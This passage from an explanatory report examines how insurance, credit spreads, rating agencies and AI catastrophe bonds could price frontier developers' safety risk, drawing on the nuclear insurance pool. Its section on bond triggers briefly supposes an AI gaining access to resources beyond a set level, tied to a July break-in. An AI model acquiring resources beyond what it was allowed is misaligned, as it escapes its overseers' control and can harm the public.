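The average loss is the same, but the premium has more than quadrupled. Few companies would pay $126,000 to insure against an expected loss of $20,000, so the insurer may not offer the policy. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, says in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that insurers can't afford "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

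Insurers also charge more when they don't know the odds of a claim. If half the clients have a 1% chance of a claim and half have a 3% chance, an insurer that can't tell them apart might charge everyone as if the chance were 2%. The safer clients may then leave, and the insurer loses money on the rest. An insurer can reduce this problem, called adverse selection, by inspecting clients before insuring them.

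### Why an insurer can look inside

An insurer negotiates directly with the company, so it can make coverage conditional on an inspection, promise to keep the company's secrets, and refuse to sell a policy. Someone who buys shares on an exchange doesn't deal with the company, so they can't require an inspection. US rules also limit what a listed company can tell one investor in private.

An insurer has other tools after the sale. According to the legal research group LawAI, it can make safety standards a condition of cover, charge safer clients lower premiums, audit clients, and refuse claims from those who break the terms. In 2022, the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy because the client had wrongly said that it protected its systems with multi-factor authentication. The client agreed to the cancellation. A shareholder misled in the same way would usually have had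 to prove recklessness and a loss.

However, investors rarely learn what the insurer finds. The insurer must keep it confidential, and US companies don't generally have to publish their premiums. An insurer could double a developer's premium after discovering that the developer's test environments leak, without any effect on the share price.

The policy most closely tied to false statements about safety is directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which covers shareholder suits. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in that market for their book *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010). They found that D&O insurers consider a company's governance when they set the premium, but do little to monitor it afterwards. Baker and Griffith wanted companies to publish their premiums and policy limits so that investors could use the insurers' judgment.

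Anthropic gave investors a small piece of this information when it disclosed rising D&O costs (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). But premiums usually rise when a company lists, because it then has many more shareholders who could sue, so investors can learn little about safety from the increase.

### Writing AI out of policies

Many business policies don't mention AI, so a client may be covered for AI failures that the insurer never considered. Insurers call this "silent AI". In late 2025, three large American insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. Berkley's proposed wording covered any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions.

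Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest exclusion for general liability policies removes cover for injuries, property damage, and harms such as defamation. A narrower version removes cover only for harms such as defamation.

In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers preparing to exclude AI. In September, a think tank reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). By November, exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). The September and November findings can both be true, because insurers usually add exclusions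 when policies come up for renewal.

The new wording will cause disputes over coverage, as Lyons (2026) anticipates in *Arising Out of AI?*. If a chatbot drafts an advert, an employee rewrites half of it and a rival sues over a false statement, lawyers can argue for years about whether the lawsuit arose out of AI.

An exclusion is very weak evidence of one company's safety when the insurer adds it to every policy of the same kind, since a careful hospital and a careless recruiter would both get it. At most, it shows that the insurer can't price AI risk as a class, or that clients wouldn't pay the price. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, treats it as a market-wide problem and proposes four policy changes to strengthen the AI insurance market.

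Investors could learn more from an insurer's refusal to cover an AI developer if most developers were insured. If five of six had passed an insurer's tests and bought large policies, investors would have reason to wonder whether the sixth was riskier. They would also need to know that the sixth had applied for insurance, since a rich company may prefer to pay its own claims.

### Policies that cover AI

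A few insurers instead sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has done so since 2018. It tests a model and then insures the seller's promise about how the model will perform. In April 2025, the Canadian company Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the model first. If a chatbot answered 95% of questions correctly in the assessment and later only 85%, the policy could pay for resulting claims.

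The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) works with large insurers to provide policies for companies that meet its own safety standard, according to The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025). The standard, AIUC-1, draws on existing ones such as the US government's framework for managing AI risk and adds requirements that auditors can check, according to Fortune (2025). AIUC's founders include Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, a former chief operating officer of the evaluator METR.

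In February 2026, AIUC announced a policy for the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) says that the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from an agent's false statements, and that traditional insurers back it. The standard has 50 requirements, and AIUC modelled its approach partly on Moody's credit ratings. That model is not entirely reassuring, since many investors relied on credit ratings before 2008. AIUC helps set the standard and earns money when companies meet it. But unlike rating agencies, which didn't have to pay when a highly rated bond defaulted, the insurers behind AIUC lose money if the tests are too easy.

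These insurers need new tests because ordinary security checks miss most AI failures. Erin Kenneally, who founded a company that supplies underwriters with evidence about AI risk, says standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*). Her company would benefit if insurers believed this, but it is plausible, since a control such as a strong password policy doesn't stop a chatbot from inventing a refund.

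Specialist policies also advertise limits of only tens of millions of dollars, which may be enough for a faulty customer-service agent but is small compared with the harms a frontier model could cause. And an insurer that tests such an agent learns little about whether the developer can control its unreleased models.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have bought

Little is known about the developers' own insurance. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with Aon's help, though another source said the figure was much lower. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential claims. Even $300 million is about 0.02% of the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was recently seeking. Kalinich said that insurers didn't yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide models.

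Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. Investors would then bear losses they might have expected insurers to cover.

Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and Sellers reports that its insurance did not cover all of it. The company has also given some customers indemnities with no upper limit, which an insurer would find hard to price.

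Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for larger losses (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

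An executive at the insurer Liberty called the warning in Anthropic's IPO filing "a signal" (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*). The warning is better evidence about the insurance market than about Anthropic. Any frontier developer could truthfully give the same warning, and the filing doesn't show whether insurers inspected Anthropic's safety work, what they charged, or whether any refused.

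A policy limit also weakens an insurer's incentive to look for catastrophic risks. An insurer that has sold $300 million of cover loses $300 million whether the damage is $1 billion or $10 trillion. Like a shareholder with limited liability, it has no financial reason to care about the difference. It will mostly look for failures that lead to ordinary lawsuits, since those are far more likely to cost it money.

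### The first claims

Insurers use past claims to decide what to charge, and lawsuits against OpenAI are beginning to provide some. The New York Times and groups of authors have sued it for copyright infringement, with possible damages in the billions. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued over his conversations with ChatGPT. Seven more suits followed on one day that November, several of them over other suicides. Insurers can learn little about safety from the copyright cases, but the suicide cases concern harm that the product allegedly helped cause.

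That is still a tiny record. With n independent claims, an actuary's 90% margin of error for how often claims occur is roughly

margin of error = 1.645 / √n

An estimate of claim frequency based on ten claims has a margin of error of 52% in either direction. Actuaries traditionally want 1,082 claims to reduce that margin to 5%. Estimating the size of claims takes even more data, because a few huge awards can make up most of the total.

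The suits are also too recent to show what a typical claim costs. Judges have to decide how far a developer is responsible for what its chatbot says, and one early ruling could affect hundreds of later cases. Many settlements will be confidential, so the insurer that pays may learn what a claim costs while its rivals and the developer's shareholders do not. Investors could still learn from the evidence, because some of the developer's internal documents may become public at trial. People suing over an injury can demand those documents without first meeting the special requirements for securities fraud suits.

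### Insurers as regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can do much of a regulator's work, and sometimes do it better. American car insurers, for example, fund the crash tests that many buyers use to compare cars. Insurers see claims from many companies, so they may know more than a government agency about what causes accidents. They also lose money when they misjudge risk.

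AIUC's founders hope to repeat this with AI. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, Kvist and Dattani describe how technical standards, regular audits and insurance could make companies confident enough to adopt AI agents. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, gives the example of Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia, where fire insurance rewarded safer building. All three work for AIUC or advise it, so they would profit if others accepted their argument.

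Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often lack the ability or the incentive to make clients safer. Inspecting clients closely is expensive. If one insurer pays for research into which precautions work, its rivals can copy the results, and a client who dislikes an insurer's safety demands can switch to a less strict one. It is often cheaper for an insurer to raise the premium, cap the payout or exclude the risk than to make the client safer.

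Cyber insurance provides some evidence for and against the idea that insurers can price AI safety risk. Tomei and colleagues present it as a precedent for AI, because cyber insurers reduce premiums for better security or turn away clients whose security is too weak. But for years many of them relied on short questionnaires and sold cover cheaply. They raised prices sharply and started insisting on controls such as multi-factor authentication only after a wave of ransomware claims around 2020. Cyber claims were frequent enough for insurers to learn from them quickly, whereas an AI developer's first catastrophic failure might be the only one they can learn from.

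### The nuclear pool

Nuclear power is the best test of both arguments, because insurers had to cover it before they had any record of serious accidents. No single company would take the risk in the 1950s, so American insurers formed pools, in which many of them each took a small share. The Price-Anderson Act then capped operators' liability, and the government at first promised to add $500 million to the $60 million that insurers could provide. Congress later replaced the government's money with contributions from the industry:

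| Layer | Who pays for harm to the public | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | The insurance pool | $500 million per site |
| Second | Every reactor operator, after an accident at any plant | About $166 million per reactor, or $16 billion in total |
| Beyond that | Whatever Congress decides | Not set |

The pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, employs engineers who inspect plants, and their findings affect the premium. In the early 2020s, a single-reactor site paid about $1.3 million a year for $450 million of cover. Even if the pool had no other costs, that premium would cover a full $450 million payout only about once every 350 years per site.

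Inspection didn't prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for which the pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Afterwards, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experts to grade each plant. The operators also own a separate insurer that covers damage to the plants themselves. It requires membership of the institute and takes its grades into account. Unplanned shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. Government regulators also became much stricter after the accident, so insurers and the institute weren't solely responsible for the fall.

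This record supports Ben-Shahar and Logue more than Abraham and Schwarcz, but the conditions were unusual. Operators must buy the insurance to keep their licences. They can't shop around for a more lenient liability insurer because there is effectively only one. That insurer also doesn't have to worry that rivals will copy its research. The second layer makes every operator pay for the worst operator's mistakes, so some of the pressure came from other power companies.

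Even here, the public and shareholders see little of the results, because the institute keeps its grades confidential to encourage operators to be candid. An investor in a power company has to rely on the government regulator's public reports.

### What carries over to AI

The layers would be fairly easy to copy. Insurers could form a pool to insure frontier developers, hire outside evaluators to inspect them, and make inspection a condition of cover. In a second layer, developers would share the cost of a disaster, much as Friedman proposes. But the state would probably have to make the insurance compulsory, because a developer with billions of dollars in cash could otherwise avoid inspection by not buying insurance.

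The amounts would also have to be far larger than the nuclear fund's total of about $16 billion, which is roughly 1% of Anthropic's market value in late November. That fund would not have covered Fukushima, where the operator has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, several times the fund's size. A low cap on AI liability would make cover easier to sell, because insurers would know their largest possible loss, but victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the cap.

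Engineers' knowledge of reactors transfers less well to AI. American insurers can draw on more than 4,000 reactor-years of operation, and plants change slowly. AI developers replace their models so often that an inspection in January could be out of date by June. Insurers could require a new test before each release, but they would need access to unreleased models to catch the dangers that worried developers' own staff in November.

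Correlated failures are harder to deal with. A nuclear accident usually affects one site, although several reactors there may fail together, as at Fukushima. Tomei and colleagues warn that when many industries build on the same few AI models, one failure can cascade across all of them. An insurer would do better to inspect a model's developer once than to inspect 1,000 companies that use the model, because inspecting those companies doesn't make their failures independent. Catastrophe bonds could provide more capital by passing some of the risk to investors, but someone would still have to estimate the odds of such failures.

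## Lenders and catastrophe bonds

Ordinary lenders also have to estimate the odds of ruin, because a company bankrupted by a disaster can't repay them. They have more reason than shareholders to dislike a gamble, since they share the losses but not the gains. In the earlier valuation example, a developer's share price rose 12.5% when it skipped safety tests, even though its yearly hazard doubled. Its lenders would receive the same interest as before but face twice the risk of losing their money, so its bonds should fall in price while its shares rise.

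### From a spread to a probability

A borrower's credit spread has to cover what lenders expect to lose. Each year there is a probability h, the hazard rate, that the company defaults. Lenders then usually get some of their money back from whatever the company still owns, and that fraction is the recovery rate, R. To do as well on average as they would with a government bond, they need roughly

spread = h × (1 − R)

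If a company has a 0.5% chance each year of defaulting because of an AI disaster, and lenders would recover 40% of what they are owed (a common assumption), that risk should add 0.5% × 0.6, or 0.3 percentage points, to the company's credit spread. On $10 billion of debt, that is $30 million a year.

The formula can be rearranged as h = spread / (1 − R), so a company's spread puts a ceiling on how likely its lenders think a default is. If the spread is 0.6% and lenders expect to recover 40% in a default, they can't think the company has much more than a 1% chance of defaulting each year, or they would expect to lose money compared with a government bond. They probably think the chance is lower, because part of the spread usually compensates them for other things, such as the risk that the default comes in a general crash or the difficulty of selling the bond. The ceiling also depends on the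 recovery rate. If lenders expected to get back 70%, the same spread would be consistent with a 2% chance of default each year.

The ceiling covers default from any cause, but only before the debt is due. Investors can learn very little from a five-year spread about a disaster in year eight, or about harm to other people that doesn't bankrupt the company. Extinction shouldn't affect the spread, because government bonds would be worthless too.

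### What it costs to insure AI companies' debt

Traders can bet on a default through a credit default swap. One side pays a yearly fee, and the other covers the loss if the borrower defaults, so the fee works much like a spread. *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* (Duprey, 2026) gives five-year swap prices for 25 November 2026. The last two columns apply the formula with a 40% recovery rate.

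| Borrower | Yearly fee | Ceiling on the yearly chance of default | Ceiling over five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoreWeave | 13.14% | 21.9% | 71% |
| Oracle | 3.77% | 6.3% | 28% |
| SpaceX | 2.96% | 4.9% | 22% |

Duprey puts CoreWeave's implied chance of default within five years at 68%, close to the result from the simple formula. Quotes also differ between data providers. Eastmoney's *AI债务风险骤升* (2026) reported that CoreWeave's fee reached 15.34% that day.

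Safety can't explain the order of the companies in the table. CoreWeave rents out computing power and Oracle builds data centres, and neither trains frontier models. SpaceX owns xAI, which got an F in the AI Safety Index, yet its debt is the cheapest of the three to insure. Cash explains the order better. SpaceX had $93.5 billion in cash, while Oracle had $36.4 billion and owed $155.9 billion.

The ceilings don't rule out much either. SpaceX's swap price is equally consistent with investors fearing a 0.5% yearly chance that Grok ruins the company and with their never having considered that risk.

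A stronger borrower would provide a tighter ceiling. *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026) lists credit ratings of AAA for Microsoft, AA+ for Alphabet, AA for Amazon and BBB− for Oracle. According to Euronext, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each owe less than a year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, while Oracle owes about 4.3 years' worth. But even a scandal that halved Alphabet's profits would leave it able to repay its lenders, so a very low spread on its debt would be weak evidence about its ordinary safety practices.

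### Why the prices move

The cost of insuring Oracle's debt has risen almost fivefold in a year.

| Date | Yearly fee | Explanation in the press |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | 0.80% | Heavy borrowing to build AI infrastructure |
| Mid-July 2026 | 1.98% | A credit downgrade, and a new rival to OpenAI's models |
| 25 November 2026 | 3.77% | Growing worry about AI companies' debt |
| 4 December 2026 | 3.85% | Reports that OpenAI had missed its revenue goal by nearly 20% |

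The first figure comes from Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025), the second from 赵's *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*, and the last from BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. None of the explanations involves safety. Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026), which covers an earlier record in October, also cites doubts about whether data centres would earn enough.

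The records of 25 November came a day after Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their unreleased models, but the simpler explanation is that investors were retreating from AI debt in general. Oracle's fee had already climbed steeply over the previous three months, and CoreWeave's rose by a record 2.09 points on 25 November. Oracle's lenders still had some reason to care about the report, because a model that OpenAI can't release won't help it pay Oracle's bills.

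Safety news would be hard to spot among these movements. On 4 December alone, Oracle's fee rose by 0.21 points. Fear of a disaster could explain that rise only if investors had raised their estimate of the yearly hazard by about 0.35 points.

Treasury & Risk (2025) reported that banks which had financed Oracle-linked construction were buying swaps to hedge their loans, so some of the demand for swaps doesn't reflect a view about default. Trading in Oracle's swaps reached about $9.2 billion in ten weeks, up from $410 million in the same period a year earlier.

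The supply of bonds also affects their prices. In February 2026, Oracle said how much it would borrow that year and that it would also sell shares. Its bonds gained, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026), and Fortune (2026) noted that the spread on Meta's bonds narrowed by about 0.03 points. Meta's lenders had learned that fewer Oracle bonds would compete with the ones they held, but nothing new about Meta.

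### What rating agencies examine

Many lenders rely on the three big rating agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Grades of BBB− and above are investment grade, and lower ones are speculative, or "junk". Many insurers and pension funds buy little or no junk debt, so a company that falls below investment grade usually pays noticeably more to borrow.

S&P cut Oracle from BBB to BBB− on 9 July 2026. Caixin's *标普下调甲骨文长期发行人信用评级至BBB-* (2026) lists S&P's reasons as rising capital spending, an uncertain path to profit, fast-changing competition and dependence on a few customers. OpenAI alone accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracted future revenue. According to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*, S&P noted that if OpenAI collapsed, Oracle would be left with data centres it couldn't fill.

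The other two agencies had raised similar concerns. Moody's flagged Oracle's reliance on a few large AI customers in September 2025 and expected Oracle's debt to grow faster than its earnings, according to AllMind. A month later, Fitch kept Oracle at BBB while forecasting that its AI investment would exceed the cash it generated (*Fitch affirms Oracle’s BBB rating amid AI infrastructure investments* (2025)). Across the industry, S&P Global Ratings is monitoring whether AI investments make money, how long demand lasts, overcapacity, and commitments that resemble debt (*AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026)).

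None of these lists includes safety, though the agencies' full reports may discuss it. But if a serious failure or a regulator stopped OpenAI from selling its models, Oracle would lose the same revenue as if OpenAI had run out of money. An agency that examines only OpenAI's ability to pay its bills therefore considers the loss to Oracle without considering safety as a possible cause.

The omission would matter if the danger is as large as some developers' own staff believe. The long-run average default rate for companies rated BBB is well under 0.5% a year. An agency that took a 0.5% yearly risk from AI disasters seriously would therefore struggle to give any frontier developer an investment-grade rating, however much cash it had.

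### Anthropic's debt

Anthropic already has one credit rating. KBRA, a smaller agency, gave the company BB+, the highest junk grade, in June 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 许 in *Anthropic信用评级曝光*. The rating was for a $35 billion deal to finance AI chips. About $4.4 billion of that was junior debt, which exposed lenders directly to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed the rest. The junior debt yielded about 8.5% and the senior debt 5.75%.

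Both kinds of debt came from the same deal, so the 2.75-point gap is probably the cleanest available price for a frontier developer's credit risk. If lenders expected to recover 40% of their money after a default, the gap implies they thought Anthropic was at most about 4.6 percentage points a year more likely to default than Broadcom. If they expected to recover nothing, the figure is 2.75 points. Both figures include every way Anthropic could fail, such as slower sales or a price war. The gap also includes the extra yield that lenders want for being repaid last.

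KBRA saw the company's revenue and adjusted operating income but not its free cash flow, and it used a risk score in place of a full financial model. Given how little financial information it had, KBRA is unlikely to have studied the company's test environments.

The three big rating agencies had not published ratings of Anthropic by late October, according to 董 (2026) in *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级*. Bankers had been pressing for investment-grade ratings for both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Rao (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) reported that fund managers expected a BB rating, which is below investment grade, and that Anthropic had $900.9 billion of commitments running to 2045. One portfolio manager quoted by 董 thought the rating would depend on those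 commitments, the company's short history and its circular dealings with suppliers such as Broadcom.

The interest rate on Anthropic's $15 billion credit line adjusts automatically with the company's credit rating. Anthropic pays 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate if it has an A rating and 1.25 points above it if it has a BBB−. If it borrowed the full amount, having the A rating instead of the BBB− would save it $75 million a year. Lenders could in principle reward good safety practices in the same way, by tying the interest rate to a safety grade.

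### Bonds that pay out after an AI disaster

The price of ordinary debt reflects safety risk along with every other reason a company might fail. A catastrophe bond that pays out only after an AI disaster could give investors a price for safety risk alone. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes how one might work. No developer seems to have issued one, though catastrophe bonds for cyberattacks already exist.

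Suppose a developer wants $100 million of cover for three years:

1. The developer, as sponsor, sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to hold the money. The vehicle sells $100 million of bonds to investors.
2. The vehicle keeps the $100 million in safe assets as collateral, so the money is there even if the developer goes bankrupt.
3. The developer pays investors a yearly coupon. AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount, because investors want a lot of extra return for a risk nobody can model well. The total is 10% to 14%. At 12%, the developer pays $12 million a year.
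4. If a disaster meets the conditions written into the bond, called the trigger, the vehicle releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage.
5. If there is no such disaster, investors get their $100 million back after three years, having earned $36 million in coupons.

If the 2% estimate is right and any disaster would wipe out their whole investment, investors should expect to lose $2 million a year and keep $10 million. They would break even if the yearly chance of a payout were 12%, so a buyer might believe the chance is anywhere between 0% and 12%. One bond's coupon is therefore a poor guide to the odds. Differences between developers' coupons would be more informative, provided the bonds had the same trigger.

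AI Frontiers proposes to reflect those differences by charging each developer a base rate plus a surcharge set by a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent grade of its safety practices. To get a grade, developers would have to publish risk measurements and let outsiders audit them. This requirement could do more to detect risk than the bond price, because the auditors would see things that bond traders can't.

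A separate proposal, for AI risk bonds, covers harm from today's systems and pays victims directly. Its theoretical model treats the overall impact of an AI system as uncertain. Investors' beliefs about that impact follow a bell-shaped curve with mean μ and width s, and the bond pays out if the impact falls below a threshold τ:

chance of payout = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ) / s))

For example, if μ is 0, τ is −10 and s is 2, the chance is 0.67%. A safer system with a μ of 2 would cut it to 0.25%. Better disclosure that left μ at 0 but reduced s to 1.5 would cut it to 0.13%. Either change could let the developer pay a lower yield, so the model implies that markets reward better disclosure as well as safety.

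The second result depends on disclosure making investors more certain without making them more worried. A developer that revealed a leaky test environment would reduce s but also lower μ, and its yield could easily rise. Both results also depend on the shape of the curve. A logistic curve makes extreme outcomes very rare, and nobody knows whether AI disasters follow one.

### Defining the disaster

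Both proposals need a trigger that investors, victims and courts will accept. AI Frontiers describes three kinds of trigger, and the July break-in at Hugging Face shows how differently they could work.

| Trigger | Advantage | Drawback | July break-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damages awarded by a court | Accurate | Victims and investors may wait years | Probably no payout |
| A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to resources above a set level | Fast | The event may do little harm | Possibly a full payout |
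| Total AI losses across the industry | No dispute over which company was to blame | Careful developers share the cost of careless ones | No payout |

AI Frontiers suggests combining the first two. A measurable event would move the collateral into escrow, and the vehicle would pay it out once a court had confirmed who was liable. This would stop investors from withdrawing their money during a long lawsuit, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

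Somebody also has to notice the event, and two victims of the breaches disclosed in July had not. The developer has a reason to report an incident if the bond pays its legal bills, but much less reason if all the money goes to victims. Bondholders would prefer that incidents go unreported.

Advocates of AI risk bonds would let each developer write its own trigger because, they argue, nobody can list every harm in advance. Investors would then demand a higher yield if the definition were vague or lenient. But a low yield could mean either that the model is safe or that the trigger is almost impossible to meet. The proposal relies on accredited auditors, paid by the developer, to tell investors which is true. To address this conflict of interest, it would have a neutral body assign auditors in rotation and would bar them from selling the developer any other services. Developers could then not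 shop for a lenient auditor the way borrowers can still shop for a lenient rating agency.

### Estimating the odds and finding buyers

The 2% expected loss for AI cannot be tested against a record of past disasters, as the models behind hurricane bonds can. Suppose five developers issued bonds and each had a 2% chance of a disaster every year. The chance of no payout in ten years would be 36%, and it would still be 13% if the true annual risk were 4%. A decade without losses would therefore barely help investors distinguish a 2% risk from a 4% risk.

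AI Frontiers accepts that there is no loss record and proposes starting with small, custom-made bonds. An index could draw on the work of organisations such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, which already test models for dangerous abilities. Such an index can rank developers without a loss record, but bond investors need a yearly probability, and turning a rank into one is harder.

A major AI disaster would probably cause a stock market crash, which gives buyers another reason for caution. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because storms seldom coincide with crashes. AI Frontiers argues that a bondholder could hedge by betting against technology shares. With the 1% borrowing fee and 5% drift used earlier for short sellers, hedging a $100 million bond with an equal short position would cost about $6 million a year, half of the coupon. If technology shares fell 40% in the disaster,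 the hedge would recover $40 million of the $100 million loss.

AI Frontiers argues that a lack of buyers for the bonds at a plausible price would be a warning that the risk is greater than developers and regulators assume. But investors could also stay away, as many insurers have, because they can't judge the odds.

Developers may not want the bonds either. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *FT* (2026). It would pay $12 million a year for cover with an expected value of $2 million. AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could make the bonds a condition of a licence, as some governments do with insurance for nuclear plants.

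### Incentives and size

Any cover creates some moral hazard, which the surcharge is meant to offset by making careless developers pay more. In the example, though, the difference between 10% and 14% is only $4 million a year. Delaying a model by six weeks could cost a company of Anthropic's size more than $14 billion in market value, on the earlier estimate of just over 1%, so no board would do it to save $4 million. The moral hazard is also small, because $100 million of cover is trivial to a company worth $1.4 trillion.

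AI Frontiers expects the first bonds to be small. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of collateral. Regulation and growing confidence might raise the collateral to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only 4% of the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and 0.05% of a $10 trillion catastrophe.
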